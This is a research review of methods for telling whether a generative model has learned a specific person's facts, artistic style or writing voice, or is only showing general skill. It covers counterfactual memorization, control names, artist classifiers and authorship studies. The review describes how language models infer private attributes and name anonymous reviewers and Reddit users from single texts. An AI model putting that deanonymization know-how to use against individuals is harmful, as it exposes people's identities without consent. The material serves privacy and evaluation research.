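# Measuring whether an AI model has learned a specific person rather than a general skill

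## What it means for a model to have learned a person

Generative AI models learn from very large collections of text and images, which include much material by and about people, such as news reports, family photographs, paintings, forum posts and staff directories. A trained model can often paint in a named artist's style, draw a named person's face or state what a named person does for a living. It may have learned this from that person's own data, or it may be guessing well from general knowledge. The difference matters when people want their data removed. European data protection law lets them ask for the erasure of their personal data, but, as Staufer (2025) points out in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, existing methods for deleting knowledge from a model require someone to know already what to delete.

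Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna the sentence "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden" and asked for the person's occupation. GPT-5.6 Luna is a commercial large language model, a system that writes text by predicting one word or word-piece after another. It answered "entertainment", which is right because Crow is a singer, but it is difficult to tell why the model got it right.

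### Four routes to a right answer

The obvious explanation is recall, since the web holds a great deal about Crow and the model may have retained it. Recall is plausible for famous people. Wang and Song asked three current commercial models about 995 of the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia. The models recognized 93–99% of them and put 91–93% of those they recognized in the correct occupation category.

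But a name itself hints at a language, a gender, and sometimes a decade of birth. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses such hints to predict a stranger's nationality by having a language model recall famous people with the same or a similar name, so the guess rests on data about other people. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that names gave similar hints in apparent leaks of email addresses. When they prompted multilingual models with a person's name, roughly 80% of the addresses the models got right were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign was close to the name. When the prompt gave such strong cues, the models could also reconstruct addresses that had never been in their training data.

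The prompt may also imply the answer without stating it. Wang and Song chose walks and vegetables because they reveal nothing about work, but most real text reveals more. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 public Reddit profiles and asked nine language models to infer eight traits of each writer, including age, location, income and occupation. GPT-4, the most accurate, got 85.5% of the traits right on its first guess, and 71.6% of the occupations. In their example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The correct answers came from human annotators who read the same profiles, so the scores measure agreement with careful readers, not with verified biographies. The team also checked whether the models had memorized the profiles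 and found only a few common web addresses and quotations, so the models did not need to have learned about these people beforehand. After a commercial anonymizer removed place names and similar explicit clues, GPT-4 still inferred about 55% of locations correctly, down from about 86%.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) uses "memory" to mean fragments of a user's earlier messages that a chatbot system puts back into the prompt. The model rereads them each time and has learned nothing from them.

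The remaining explanation for a correct answer is luck, and lucky guesses can be more common than one might expect. Of Wang and Song's 995 figures, 382 came from film and television. Somebody who knew only that a name was on the list could answer "film and television" every time and be right in 38% of cases.

*Generic skill* is what a model would do equally well without the individual's data, and it consists of inference from the name, inference from the prompt, and luck. Privacy researchers faced the problem of ruling it out before today's chatbots existed. In an attribute inference attack, an attacker uses a trained model to fill in a missing sensitive detail in somebody's record. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared such attacks with ordinary statistical guessing, which uses population patterns and not the model. On one Texas data set,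 each method picked the 100 people it rated most likely to be Hispanic. Guessing from 5,000 other records was right for 62% of its picks, and the best attack that queried the model was right for 60%. With only 50 other records, guessing dropped to 24%, while an attack that used the model's internal activity reached 50%. In that second setting, the model revealed population patterns. The people whose records had trained the model were at no greater risk than people whose records had not.

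### A definition by subtraction

If generic skill is what remains when a person's data is absent, the natural way to isolate the rest is to take the data away and see what changes. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, worked this out for single documents. Their measure for a document *x* is

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)]$$

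Here *S* is a random portion of the training data, *A(S)* is the model trained on it, and *M* is that model's score on *x*, measured here as the share of next words it predicts correctly. The first term averages over models that saw the document and the second over models that did not. To estimate both, the team trained 400 small models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore seen by roughly 100 models and not by the other 300 or so. A sentence such as "Paris is a city in France" scores close to zero on this measure, because the models predict it well whether or not they saw it in training.

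The measure needs one change before it can be used for people. Zhang and colleagues found that among documents with near-duplicates, memorization scores fell as the number of copies rose (correlation −0.39). If a story has ten near-copies elsewhere in the collection, only about 6% of the models that missed the original will also have missed every copy (0.75 to the tenth power). Most of the "without" models have therefore been trained on some version of the story, so they differ less from the models trained on the original, and the score falls. For a celebrity with thousands of pages, each page would score close to zero, even though the model can recite the celebrity's life.

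So the thing to remove is the whole person. Write *D<sub>h</sub>* for all the training data about a person *h*, and *q<sub>h</sub>* for a set of questions or tasks about that person. *Person-specific knowledge* is then

$$K(h) = \mathbb{E}_{S \supseteq D_h}\,[M(A(S), q_h)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S \cap D_h = \varnothing}\,[M(A(S), q_h)]$$

or, in words, the expected score when the training data includes everything about the person, minus the expected score when it includes nothing. The model behind the second term is the *counterfactual model*.

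It is hard to decide what belongs in *D<sub>h</sub>*. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, count mentions, descriptions, relations to others and surrounding context as information about a person. That seems right, since facts about a person can remain in unexpected places. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), for example, a model given a list of American presidents that broke off in the middle of John Adams's dates finished the dates and went on to Jefferson and Madison, although the researchers had filtered the matching text out of its training data. Deleting one page about Adams would therefore not have kept the model from learning about him.

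The larger obstacle is the cost of retraining. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, had to retrain a small model 50 times to test 50 phrases, and nobody will retrain a commercial system for each person who asks. Researchers who train their own models can plan the comparison from the start, as Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did in *Hubble* with inserted biographies. For everyone else, Tiwari and colleagues propose a substitute that requires no retraining. They divide the probability that the model continues a passage with its true ending by the average probability of the same ending after many unrelated openings. "John Doe" is a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by", but the name is a stock placeholder that also follows many other openings, so the ratio stays low. In the largest Llama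 and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have counted as memorized failed this check and appeared to be merely common. On the 50 phrases, the ratio correlated with the true counterfactual measure at 0.71, which is encouraging but far too weak to treat the two as interchangeable.

### How the control decides the answer

For questions about people, the usual substitute is a *control name*, which is an invented or altered name. The tester asks the same questions about the control name as about the real one and marks the answers against the real person's facts. The control's score shows how often a model would get those facts right by guessing alone.

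In an invented example, a model correctly answers 70% of a set of questions about a Finnish architect from a family of architects. The questions cover her occupation, birthplace, languages, education and similar facts. A laboratory with unlimited money retrains the model without any of her data, and the new model still answers 55% correctly, so her person-specific share is 15 percentage points. A tester who can't afford to retrain the model tries two sets of control names instead.

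| Stand-in for "without her data" | Score | Points that look person-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual model | 55% | 15 |
| Similar-sounding names (other Finnish women) | 50% | 20 |
| Unrelated names (from other countries, men and women) | 20% | 50 |

The model and its answers about the architect are the same in every row. With the unrelated names, the tester credits the model with 50 points of knowledge about her, more than three times the true figure, because those names also remove everything a Finnish woman's name suggests: a Finnish birthplace, the Finnish language, a Finnish university. The similar-sounding names keep those hints and give a much closer estimate. It is still five points too high because the substitutes lose the link between her actual surname and a family of architects.

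A control name can also be too similar to the real one. When Wang and Song changed a single character in a famous name, the three models connected it to the real figure in 66–95% of cases. With wholly invented names, the models claimed to know the person in only 5–20%. If a model takes a control name for a misspelling, the control's score partly reflects data about the real person. If the architect's controls had been of that kind, they might have scored 65%, and her lead over them would have been only five points.

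The instructions given to the model also affect what the results show. In the Crow experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation for 17.0% of the real names and none of the invented ones, in otherwise identical sentences. This is good evidence that those answers came from knowledge of the person. But Wang and Song had told the model to leave the occupation undetermined unless the text supported one, so it declined to guess for the invented names, and the zero doesn't show how well it would have guessed if told to. For gender, which a first name strongly suggests, all three models often broke the same rule for invented people too.

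The same logic applies to memorized text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced the exact last ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages outside its training data about 24% as often as it did for passages inside it. So roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was text the model could predict without having seen it. The paper's statistical test can limit such false alarms to a chosen rate, but only if the comparison passages are absent from the training data and otherwise resemble the ones being tested. Likewise, a percentage for what a model knows about a person is hard to interpret without knowing what control was used.

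### What there is to learn, and what a tester can see

Besides facts such as occupation, a model can learn a person's face, an artist's visual style, or a writer's voice (habits of wording and rhythm). Generic skill takes a different form in each. A competent painting of a misty harbour will sometimes resemble a particular artist's work, and a portrait of a typical man of sixty will resemble some men of sixty.

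For style, face and voice, we also need to distinguish memorization from imitation. *Memorization* is retaining particular training content, such as a photograph or a paragraph. *Imitation* is producing new output in which the person is recognizable but no training item has been copied, such as a known face in a scene that no camera recorded. Researchers use these terms more loosely. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), presents definitions of memorization based on exact copying, approximate copying, the prompt needed to extract the content, and the effect of removing training data. It lists how to distinguish useful generalization from memorization as an open question.

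How much a tester can establish depends on their access. With *black-box* access, which is all that nearly everyone outside AI companies has, the tester sees only the model's outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and its internal activity. Access to the training data is separate from both, and a tester needs it to look up whether the data includes a person or to retrain the model without them.

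Three measures recur in this work. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, built so that similar items have similar lists; comparing two faces or two paintings then becomes comparing two lists. *Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a sentence of tokens *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>T</sub>* it is

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

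where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the next token after reading the ones before it. Suppose a model that has read "Jane's profession is" gives "biologist" a probability of 0.20 and "carpenter" 0.05. The two words then contribute 1.6 and 3.0, and the lower number marks the more expected word. The *AUC* grades a test that sorts cases into two groups: it is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

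### Whether the data was used, and what the model knows

Much of the research that seems to be about individuals addresses only whether a given record was in the training data. This is called *membership inference*, and it works poorly on language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to test the strongest known attacks fairly, and the AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. Luo and colleagues tested eight methods on passages containing email addresses and got AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60.

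High scores can also mislead when the training and test data differ in ways unrelated to what the model learned. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026), an attack on a standard speech collection reached an AUC of 0.938. A classifier that used only the acoustics of the recordings, without access to the model, reached 0.998 because the training and test recordings sounded different. General skill also makes scores harder to interpret. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o correctly filled in blanked-out names in 39.5% of passages from the training group and 31.6% of the others.

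Zhu and Yang test whether any information about a person was in the training data, rather than whether a particular record was, and they reach an AUC of up to 0.97 using only the model's text answers. Their theoretical argument assumes that a model never produces true facts about a person who was absent from its training data. The guessed email addresses show that this assumption is too strong, and it overstates how strongly one correct detail suggests that the person was in the data.

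Even a reliable test of whether a page was in the training data would not show what the model knows about a person. A model can train on a page and retain nothing of it, or state a fact from a page it never saw because the fact also appeared elsewhere in its training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a passage was in the training data and how easily they could extract its text. Someone who wants to know whether a company used their data needs a membership test, but someone who wants a fact removed needs what Staufer asks for, an account of what the model knows about one particular person, which has to be established fact by fact.

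## Testing for an artist's or writer's style

Testers can't look up whether a picture or text is in someone's style the way they can look up a fact about a person, so researchers use a second model to judge whose work the tested model's output resembles. A high score may mean that the tested model has learned the artist's or writer's style, or only that the judge's options were easy to tell apart.

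### Asking a classifier to name the artist

Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) described the simplest test for pictures in *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*. They argued that copyright liability should depend partly on what a model can imitate, and they wanted a simple way to measure that. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly released model that makes images from text prompts, and used CLIP to judge the results. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn pictures and captions into embeddings, trained so that a picture and its own caption get similar embeddings.

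The team chose 70 living artists who publish or sell their work online and who each had more than 100 pictures in the data that trained Stable Diffusion. The prompt for each was "Artwork from" followed by the artist's name. CLIP then compared the resulting picture with 73 labels: the 70 prompts, plus "Artwork", "Digital Artwork" and "Artwork from the public domain". It converts the similarities into probabilities:

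$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(s(x, t_k)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{73} \exp\left(s(x, t_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Here *s* is the similarity between the embeddings of picture *x* and label *t<sub>k</sub>*, and *τ* is a constant that controls how much of the probability goes to the closest label. The most probable label is CLIP's prediction. Over ten rounds, CLIP's predictions matched the right artist 81.0% of the time on average, and 81.2% with the 250 artists who had the most pictures in the data.

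Random guessing among 73 labels would be right 1.4% of the time. Casper and colleagues also ran the test with 70 names from a random name generator, and CLIP identified six of them, or 8.6%. A name with no artist behind it therefore still affects the picture somewhat, perhaps because it suggests a country or a gender. The gap of about 72 points between the real artists' names and the random ones is good evidence that Stable Diffusion had learned to associate something with the real names.

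CLIP can match an image to an artist's name for reasons other than style. Its probabilities have to add up to one, so the name only has to fit the image better than the other 72 labels do. Suppose one artist on the list paints dragons, and the generator has learned to associate her name with dragons. CLIP will then match any competent dragon the generator produces to her name, even one painted with skills learned from other artists' dragons. The three generic labels do little to prevent this, because "Digital Artwork" fits a dragon less closely than a dragon painter's name does.

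The judge, CLIP, is also closely related to the generator. As Casper and colleagues explain, image generators of this kind are trained with CLIP-style encoders, which makes them roughly CLIP in reverse. If CLIP associates an artist with the wrong thing, the generator may paint that thing and CLIP may still match the image to the artist.

A second experiment did not use artists' names in the judging. The team took the top Google Images result for each artist and checked whether it was closer to ten imitations of that artist than to the 690 imitations of the others. It was closer by a statistically significant margin for 63 of the 70 artists. But when the team reassigned the real pictures to artists at random, about 16 of the 70 still passed. With the strict correction they applied, a sound test should have passed almost none. This is probably because ten pictures made from one prompt resemble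 each other, so they are not independent evidence. The correct pairings still passed far more often than the random ones, but a single picture can match on subject as easily as on style.

### Measuring the distance from an artist's usual work

In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tried to separate style from subject with a new embedding, Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD). They collected 511,921 pictures whose captions mentioned at least one of 3,840 artists, movements or media, and retrained CLIP's image network to give similar embeddings to pictures that shared a tag. Image networks usually learn to ignore changes of colour and sharpness, because these don't change the subject of a picture. The CSD training left those changes out and altered pictures only by flipping, rotating and resizing them, which does not affect style.

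Their General Style Similarity (GSS) score compares generated pictures with the average of an artist's real work. If *f(x)* is the CSD embedding of a picture, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>N</sub>* are paintings by artist *a*, and *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g<sub>M</sub>* are pictures that the model made when asked for a painting in the style of *a*, then

$$\mathrm{GSS}(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f(g_j)\cdot \bar{f}_a, \qquad \bar{f}_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)$$

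This score doesn't depend on which other artists are in the test, unlike CLIP's choice from a list. After inspecting the output for 96 artists by eye, the team suggested that a picture scoring below 0.5 lacks the artist's style and that one scoring above 0.8 very probably has it.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored high for Georges Seurat and Leonid Afremov, and low for Ruan Jia and Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name was popular in prompts. The older version 1.4 had imitated both low-scoring artists. After finishing the analysis, Somepalli and colleagues came across a press report that Rutkowski's work had been left out of the training data for 2.1. His case is the closest that any of the picture tests comes to a comparison with a counterfactual model, and the score moved in the expected direction. The team also suggested that five more artists with low scores, including Ruan Jia,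 had been excluded or removed, but it had much weaker evidence for them.

CSD is better at recognizing movements than individuals. On paintings by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, an online art collection, the closest match to a painting was by the same artist 64.6% of the time, compared with 0.09% by chance. Most errors confused artists of the same movement, such as Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, or Picasso with Georges Braque. Much of a high GSS for Sisley could therefore come from impressionism in general.

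The team also asked for fixed subjects, such as a woman reading or a dog, in each artist's style. The similarity scores for "woman" prompts rose and fell with those for unrestricted prompts, which suggests that CSD measures more than subject. But finding the right artist became much harder. The closest real picture in the collection was labeled with the right artist's name 24.5% of the time for unrestricted prompts, compared with 10.8% for women, 6.4% for houses and 4.9% for dogs.

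The score may have fallen because the subject had been helping the match all along, or because the model can't apply a style to a subject the artist rarely painted. The second explanation has some support, because the model tended to keep more of an artist's style when painting dogs if the artist's work was more varied (correlation 0.57). For an artist with a narrow range, the model may have learned how the artist paints Paris streets but little that applies to other subjects.

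### Picking one painter out of 372

Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, defined style differently. They reasoned that if a classifier can reliably pick out an artist's real works from those of many other artists, then the artist has a distinct style, and one can check whether that style appears in generated pictures.

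They gathered about 91,000 works by 372 artists from WikiArt, at least 100 for each, and trained a small classifier on 80% of them. It named the right artist for 72.8% of the remaining works. They counted an artist as recognized if the classifier correctly named at least half of that artist's works, and 89.3% of the artists met this threshold. They then generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 and OpenJourney, a version fine-tuned on pictures from the commercial generator Midjourney, using prompts that combined a painting's title with the artist's name. In these pictures, the classifier recognized only 20.2% of the artists on average. For 16 artists, it correctly named at least 75% of the generated pictures. These artists included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, but also the living painter Jacek Yerka.

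Checking the classifier on real art first improved on the 2023 test, because it showed that most of these artists can be told apart. But the prompts undid some of this benefit by naming a subject as well as an artist. If the prompt was "The water lilies by Claude Monet", the classifier could identify Monet from the lilies rather than his style.

A second, more transparent classifier tags each picture with terms from a list of 260 and looks for combinations that only one artist uses repeatedly. It ranked the right artist first for 61.6% of the artists on real works and for 12.95% on generated ones. The combination that matched Loiseau was "landscape", "simple colors" and "impressionistic". For Salomon van Ruysdael, a seventeenth-century Dutch painter, it was boats, Dutch influences and smooth texture. By the classifier's count, no other artist in the collection shared these combinations, but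 a model could produce either one without having learned anything about Loiseau or Van Ruysdael. In a small evaluation that Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) added to the published version of the paper, people judged some of the generated pictures to be no closer to the named artist than to a similar one.

Most of the difference between 81.0% and 20.2% could come from the tests rather than from different amounts of imitation, since both groups tested early versions of Stable Diffusion. Casper and colleagues chose artists with many pictures in the training data and classified the generated images using CLIP, which had only 73 labels to choose from and represents names in much the same way as the generator. Moayeri and colleagues used a longer list of artists, a classifier trained on paintings, and a rule that half of an artist's pictures must match.

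Moayeri and colleagues also note that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 use different text encoders, the components that process the prompt. Rutkowski's name could have lost its effect in 2.0 because the new encoder does not recognize it, even if his pictures are still in the training data.

### Recovering the name from the picture

In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) ran each prompt, such as one for a zodiac sign drawn as a cat, many times with a different artist's name each time. Every name appears with every subject, so the subject can't reveal the name. The dataset has 1.95 million images and covers 110 artists. Most of the images come from SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model. A small set of Midjourney images, made from users' own prompts, doesn't pair every name with every subject.

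The team trained its recognizers on 100 artists and set aside another ten. One recognizer was an ordinary classifier. Another, a prototypical network, learned to place each generated picture near the average of the artist's real works, so it can handle a new artist if someone supplies reference pictures. The team also tested CSD without retraining it. The table gives the percentage of SDXL pictures that each method matched to the right artist.

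| Method | 100 training artists, short prompts | 100 training artists, long prompts | 10 held-out artists, short prompts | 10 held-out artists, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary classifier | 76.4 | 40.7 | n/a | n/a |
| Prototypical network | 74.9 | 40.3 | 75.5 | 57.7 |
| CSD, matching to generated pictures | 66.4 | 30.1 | 84.6 | 44.4 |
| CSD, matching to real works | 31.9 | 15.3 | 74.3 | 47.4 |

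The left-hand columns are strong evidence that an artist's name changes more than just the image's subject. Even with long prompts, where other instructions compete with the name, the best methods picked the correct name out of 100 about 40% of the time. Results vary with the generator, though. For images from PixArt-Σ, another open model, the ordinary classifier was right 41.9% of the time on short prompts and 12.9% on long ones.

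The held-out results look better mainly because the method has ten names to choose from instead of 100. The ten artists were held out only from the recognizers, and SDXL may well have trained on their pictures. The results can therefore show whether a recognizer can cope with a new artist, but not what a generator does with an artist it has never seen.

The difference between the two CSD rows is more revealing. On short prompts, CSD found the right name for 66.4% of pictures when it compared them with other generated pictures, but for 31.9% when it compared them with the artists' real works. (In a smaller run that used the average of each artist's works, it reached 48.1%.) The name is therefore recognizable partly because the generator responds to it in a consistent way, which may not look much like the artist's work. A recognizer could also learn to identify an invented name, if the name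 changed the pictures consistently. The benchmark contains no invented names, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

Su and colleagues' results also suggest that the 20.2% from the WikiArt study may be too low, because a classifier trained only on real paintings can miss imitations that another classifier would catch. Their prototypical network labelled 16.5% of the generated pictures correctly when trained on real art alone, compared with 43.9% when trained on generated pictures.

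The name test hardly works for some newer image generators. Su and colleagues found that adding an artist's name to prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 often made little or no difference, even when the prompts were short. The pictures stayed close to photographs. They suspect that the developers filtered the training data, and they think the models may still produce a style if the user describes it in words. If so, these models would fail every test that relies on an artist's name, but a user who described thick brushstrokes and swirling skies might still get a Van Gogh.

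### Controls that would isolate one artist

In each of these studies, a model could have succeeded without learning an individual's style. Known controls would rule out most of the other ways to succeed, but none of the studies used all of those controls.

| Control | What it takes away | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| Invented artist names | Whatever any name suggests, such as a country or period | Casper and colleagues |
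| The same subject for every artist | The artist's favourite subjects | Somepalli and colleagues, Su and colleagues |
| Other artists of the same movement | Everything the movement has in common | Moayeri and colleagues, in the small human evaluation |
| A description of the genre, with no name | The knowledge that this artist belongs to that genre | None of the four |

The third control probably matters most for well-known painters. A simple measure would be the artist's lead over close colleagues, with the same subjects throughout:

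$$L(a) = \Pr(\text{judge picks } a \mid \text{prompt names } a) - \Pr(\text{judge picks } a \mid \text{prompt names a colleague of } a)$$

Suppose a judge picks Sisley as the artist for 40% of the pictures prompted with his name, 30% of those prompted with Monet's or Loiseau's, and 2% of those prompted with made-up French names. Sisley's lead is 38 points over the made-up names but only 10 over his colleagues. Most of the 38 points would then come from the model having learned that Sisley was an impressionist and how impressionists paint, and only the 10 would suggest that it had learned something particular to him.

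The stricter control can underestimate what the model learned from Sisley, just as a control name too close to the real one can. If the model learned impressionism partly from Sisley's own paintings, subtracting the score for Monet's name also removes some of that learning.

### Imitating a writer from samples

When a user pastes samples of someone's writing into the prompt, a model can use general imitation skill to copy the style, even if it learned nothing about that writer in training. A test for person-specific knowledge therefore has to leave such samples out of the prompt.

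In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well models imitate a person's style when given samples of their writing. They used texts by 400 ordinary people who had written emails at the energy company Enron, news articles, blogs or Reddit posts. In each test, a model received five samples of one person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and had to write the summarized text in their style. The six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, were current in early 2025.

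Wang and colleagues scored the results with four automatic tests. One identified the likely author from a list, one checked whether two texts had the same author, one compared measurable features of vocabulary and style, and one detected signs of AI writing. They first tried the tests on human texts. The same-author test was right 88–91% of the time, and the test that identified authors ranked the real one in its top five for 80–96% of texts. The models did fairly well on news and email but poorly on blogs and forum posts, where their tone became generic. Giving them more samples helped only a little, and the AI detector still identified their output easily.

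Like the painting titles in the WikiArt study, the summary could leak the writer's identity, because both what people write about and how they write can identify them. The team therefore also ran four of the models with the summary but no samples, to measure how much the topic alone reveals.

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) avoided the problem by changing the topic. It used Amazon product reviews by 100 people, selected because their style hardly varied between reviews. Each model received three of a person's reviews and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. Gupta and Ishihara evaluated the results with an embedding built for authorship, which separated same-author from different-author pairs of human reviews with an AUC of 0.96. They set the pass mark at the distance that best divided the two kinds of pairs.

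| Model | Imitations that passed as the same author |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Under the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences that matched a sample exactly. When Gupta and Ishihara compared each person's own reviews with one another, they found only 58 exact matches in total. The other prompt firmly told the models not to copy, but Gemini still reused 690 sentences. Gemini was reproducing text from its prompt, which in this report's terms is neither imitation nor memorization. Without checking for exact matches, a tester would have concluded that Gemini was more than ten times as good at impersonation as any other model.

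The people in this test should also have been easier than most to imitate, because Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 with the most consistent reviews from a pool of 2,144. They found that models imitated people with more consistent reviews more closely, except for DeepSeek 3.2, where the link was too weak to be sure of. Five of the six models still almost never passed.

### Naming a writer from a single text

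*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, released 1 December 2026) reports that models can identify an author when given one text and asked who wrote it. In the main tests, the model had no other writing samples, no list of candidates, and no web access or other tools, so it had to rely on the text and what it had learned in training.

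The largest set was 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so no model could have memorized the answers. One researcher, who had helped run the conference, did these experiments alone, with ethics approval. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest general model, named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%.

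The team also tested the models on public Reddit comments. Fable 5.2 named the username behind 31% of 1,258 comments and Opus 5.5 named 17%, although all the comments were newer than Opus 5.5. The rate varied a lot by forum. Fable 5.2 named the username behind 79% of comments in a C++ programming forum but 13% in an anthropology forum.

Lucky guesses are much less likely here than in the picture tests. A model choosing among 73 labels can be right because of a vague resemblance, but it could almost never guess an arbitrary Reddit username it had not seen before. The results for little-known writers confirm this. Opus 5.5 did not name the author of any of the 91 stories by writers it did not know. Fable 5.2 was right in all five runs for 92.7% of comments by the users it rated most familiar, and for 0.4% of comments by users it rated completely unfamiliar.

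On 2,000 of the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2's score rose from 55.4% to 76.1% when the team gave it the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers, which contained no writing samples. So the model could often pick the right person from a list when it could not produce the name unaided, and scores from tests with and without a list are not directly comparable.

### How much of this is style?

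A correct name shows that the model has learned something about the person, but that could be their research field, their opinions or their friends' papers. Desai and colleagues tested some of these possibilities. Of 1,559 public peer reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and 82 of those spelled out the reviewer's name. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the 106 and in 17% of the rest. The rest included many reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-written. Self-citation makes the task much easier, but the model can sometimes identify reviewers without it.

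The team tested how often Opus 5.5 could identify an author from the topic alone, using 34 new research papers on language processing. The model saw only five keywords or only the title and abstract, and had to suggest two researchers who work on the problem. One of its suggestions was an actual author for 12% of papers with the keywords and for 53% with the title and abstract. When Opus 5.5 saw the full text and was asked the usual question of who wrote it, it named an author of 76% of the papers. Knowing who works on what therefore accounts for much of the success with papers. The rest may be due to style, but a full paper also contains more detail about the research and more citations.

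Paraphrasing gives a rough idea of how much wording contributes. The team had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. On 398 private peer reviews by six people, most of whom co-wrote the study, accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15% for both models tested. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. Wording seems to have mattered more in the reviews than on Reddit, where more than half of the successes remained after the rewriting. The rewriting probably left some traces of style, so these figures likely understate how much style contributed.

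The reasons the models gave support the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 recognized a new story by Joyce Carol Oates from its clipped sentences, menacing speech, and subject. It identified a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* from a remark about being a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of how income relates to happiness, and British spelling. These explanations sound plausible but may not describe how the model arrived at each name.

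### Writing like someone from a username

Prompting a language model with a username is the closest equivalent to prompting an image model with an artist's name. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and forum for each of 565 Reddit accounts and asked it to write two comments in each account's style. They then gave the comments back to Opus 5.5 and asked who had written them.

| How Opus 5.5 had treated the account earlier | Accounts | Named from at least one imitation |
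|---|---|---|
| Rated it familiar and identified it from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Rated it familiar but failed to identify it | 219 | 4% |
| Identified it but did not rate it familiar | 31 | 16% |
| Neither | 149 | 0% |

The bottom row serves the same purpose as a control name. For accounts that Opus 5.5 didn't know, the username and the forum were never enough to produce a recognizable comment. The 45% in the top row therefore depends on something the model had learned about those users.

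But the same model writes the comments and judges them, so this test has the weakness of the CLIP test in a stronger form. If Opus 5.5 associates a certain user with constant complaints about compilers, it can write such a complaint and then recognize it as that user's, whether or not the user's friends would. It also identified these users from their real comments, which suggests that what it has learned about them is at least partly right. An independent judge, such as the authorship embedding that Gupta and Ishihara used, would better test whether the generated comments resemble the user's writing.

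This helps explain why models looked so weak in the two imitation studies and so strong in this one. A model can recognize a writer from one or two telling details, but to imitate a writer convincingly it has to get hundreds of small choices right. Another difference is that Wang and colleagues and Gupta and Ishihara studied ordinary writers through a few samples, while the successes in the newest study are concentrated among people who have published a great deal. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with none.

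The models have also improved. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and scored nearly twice as high on Reddit. Neither imitation study included a model of that generation, so newer models may do better than the low scores those studies reported.

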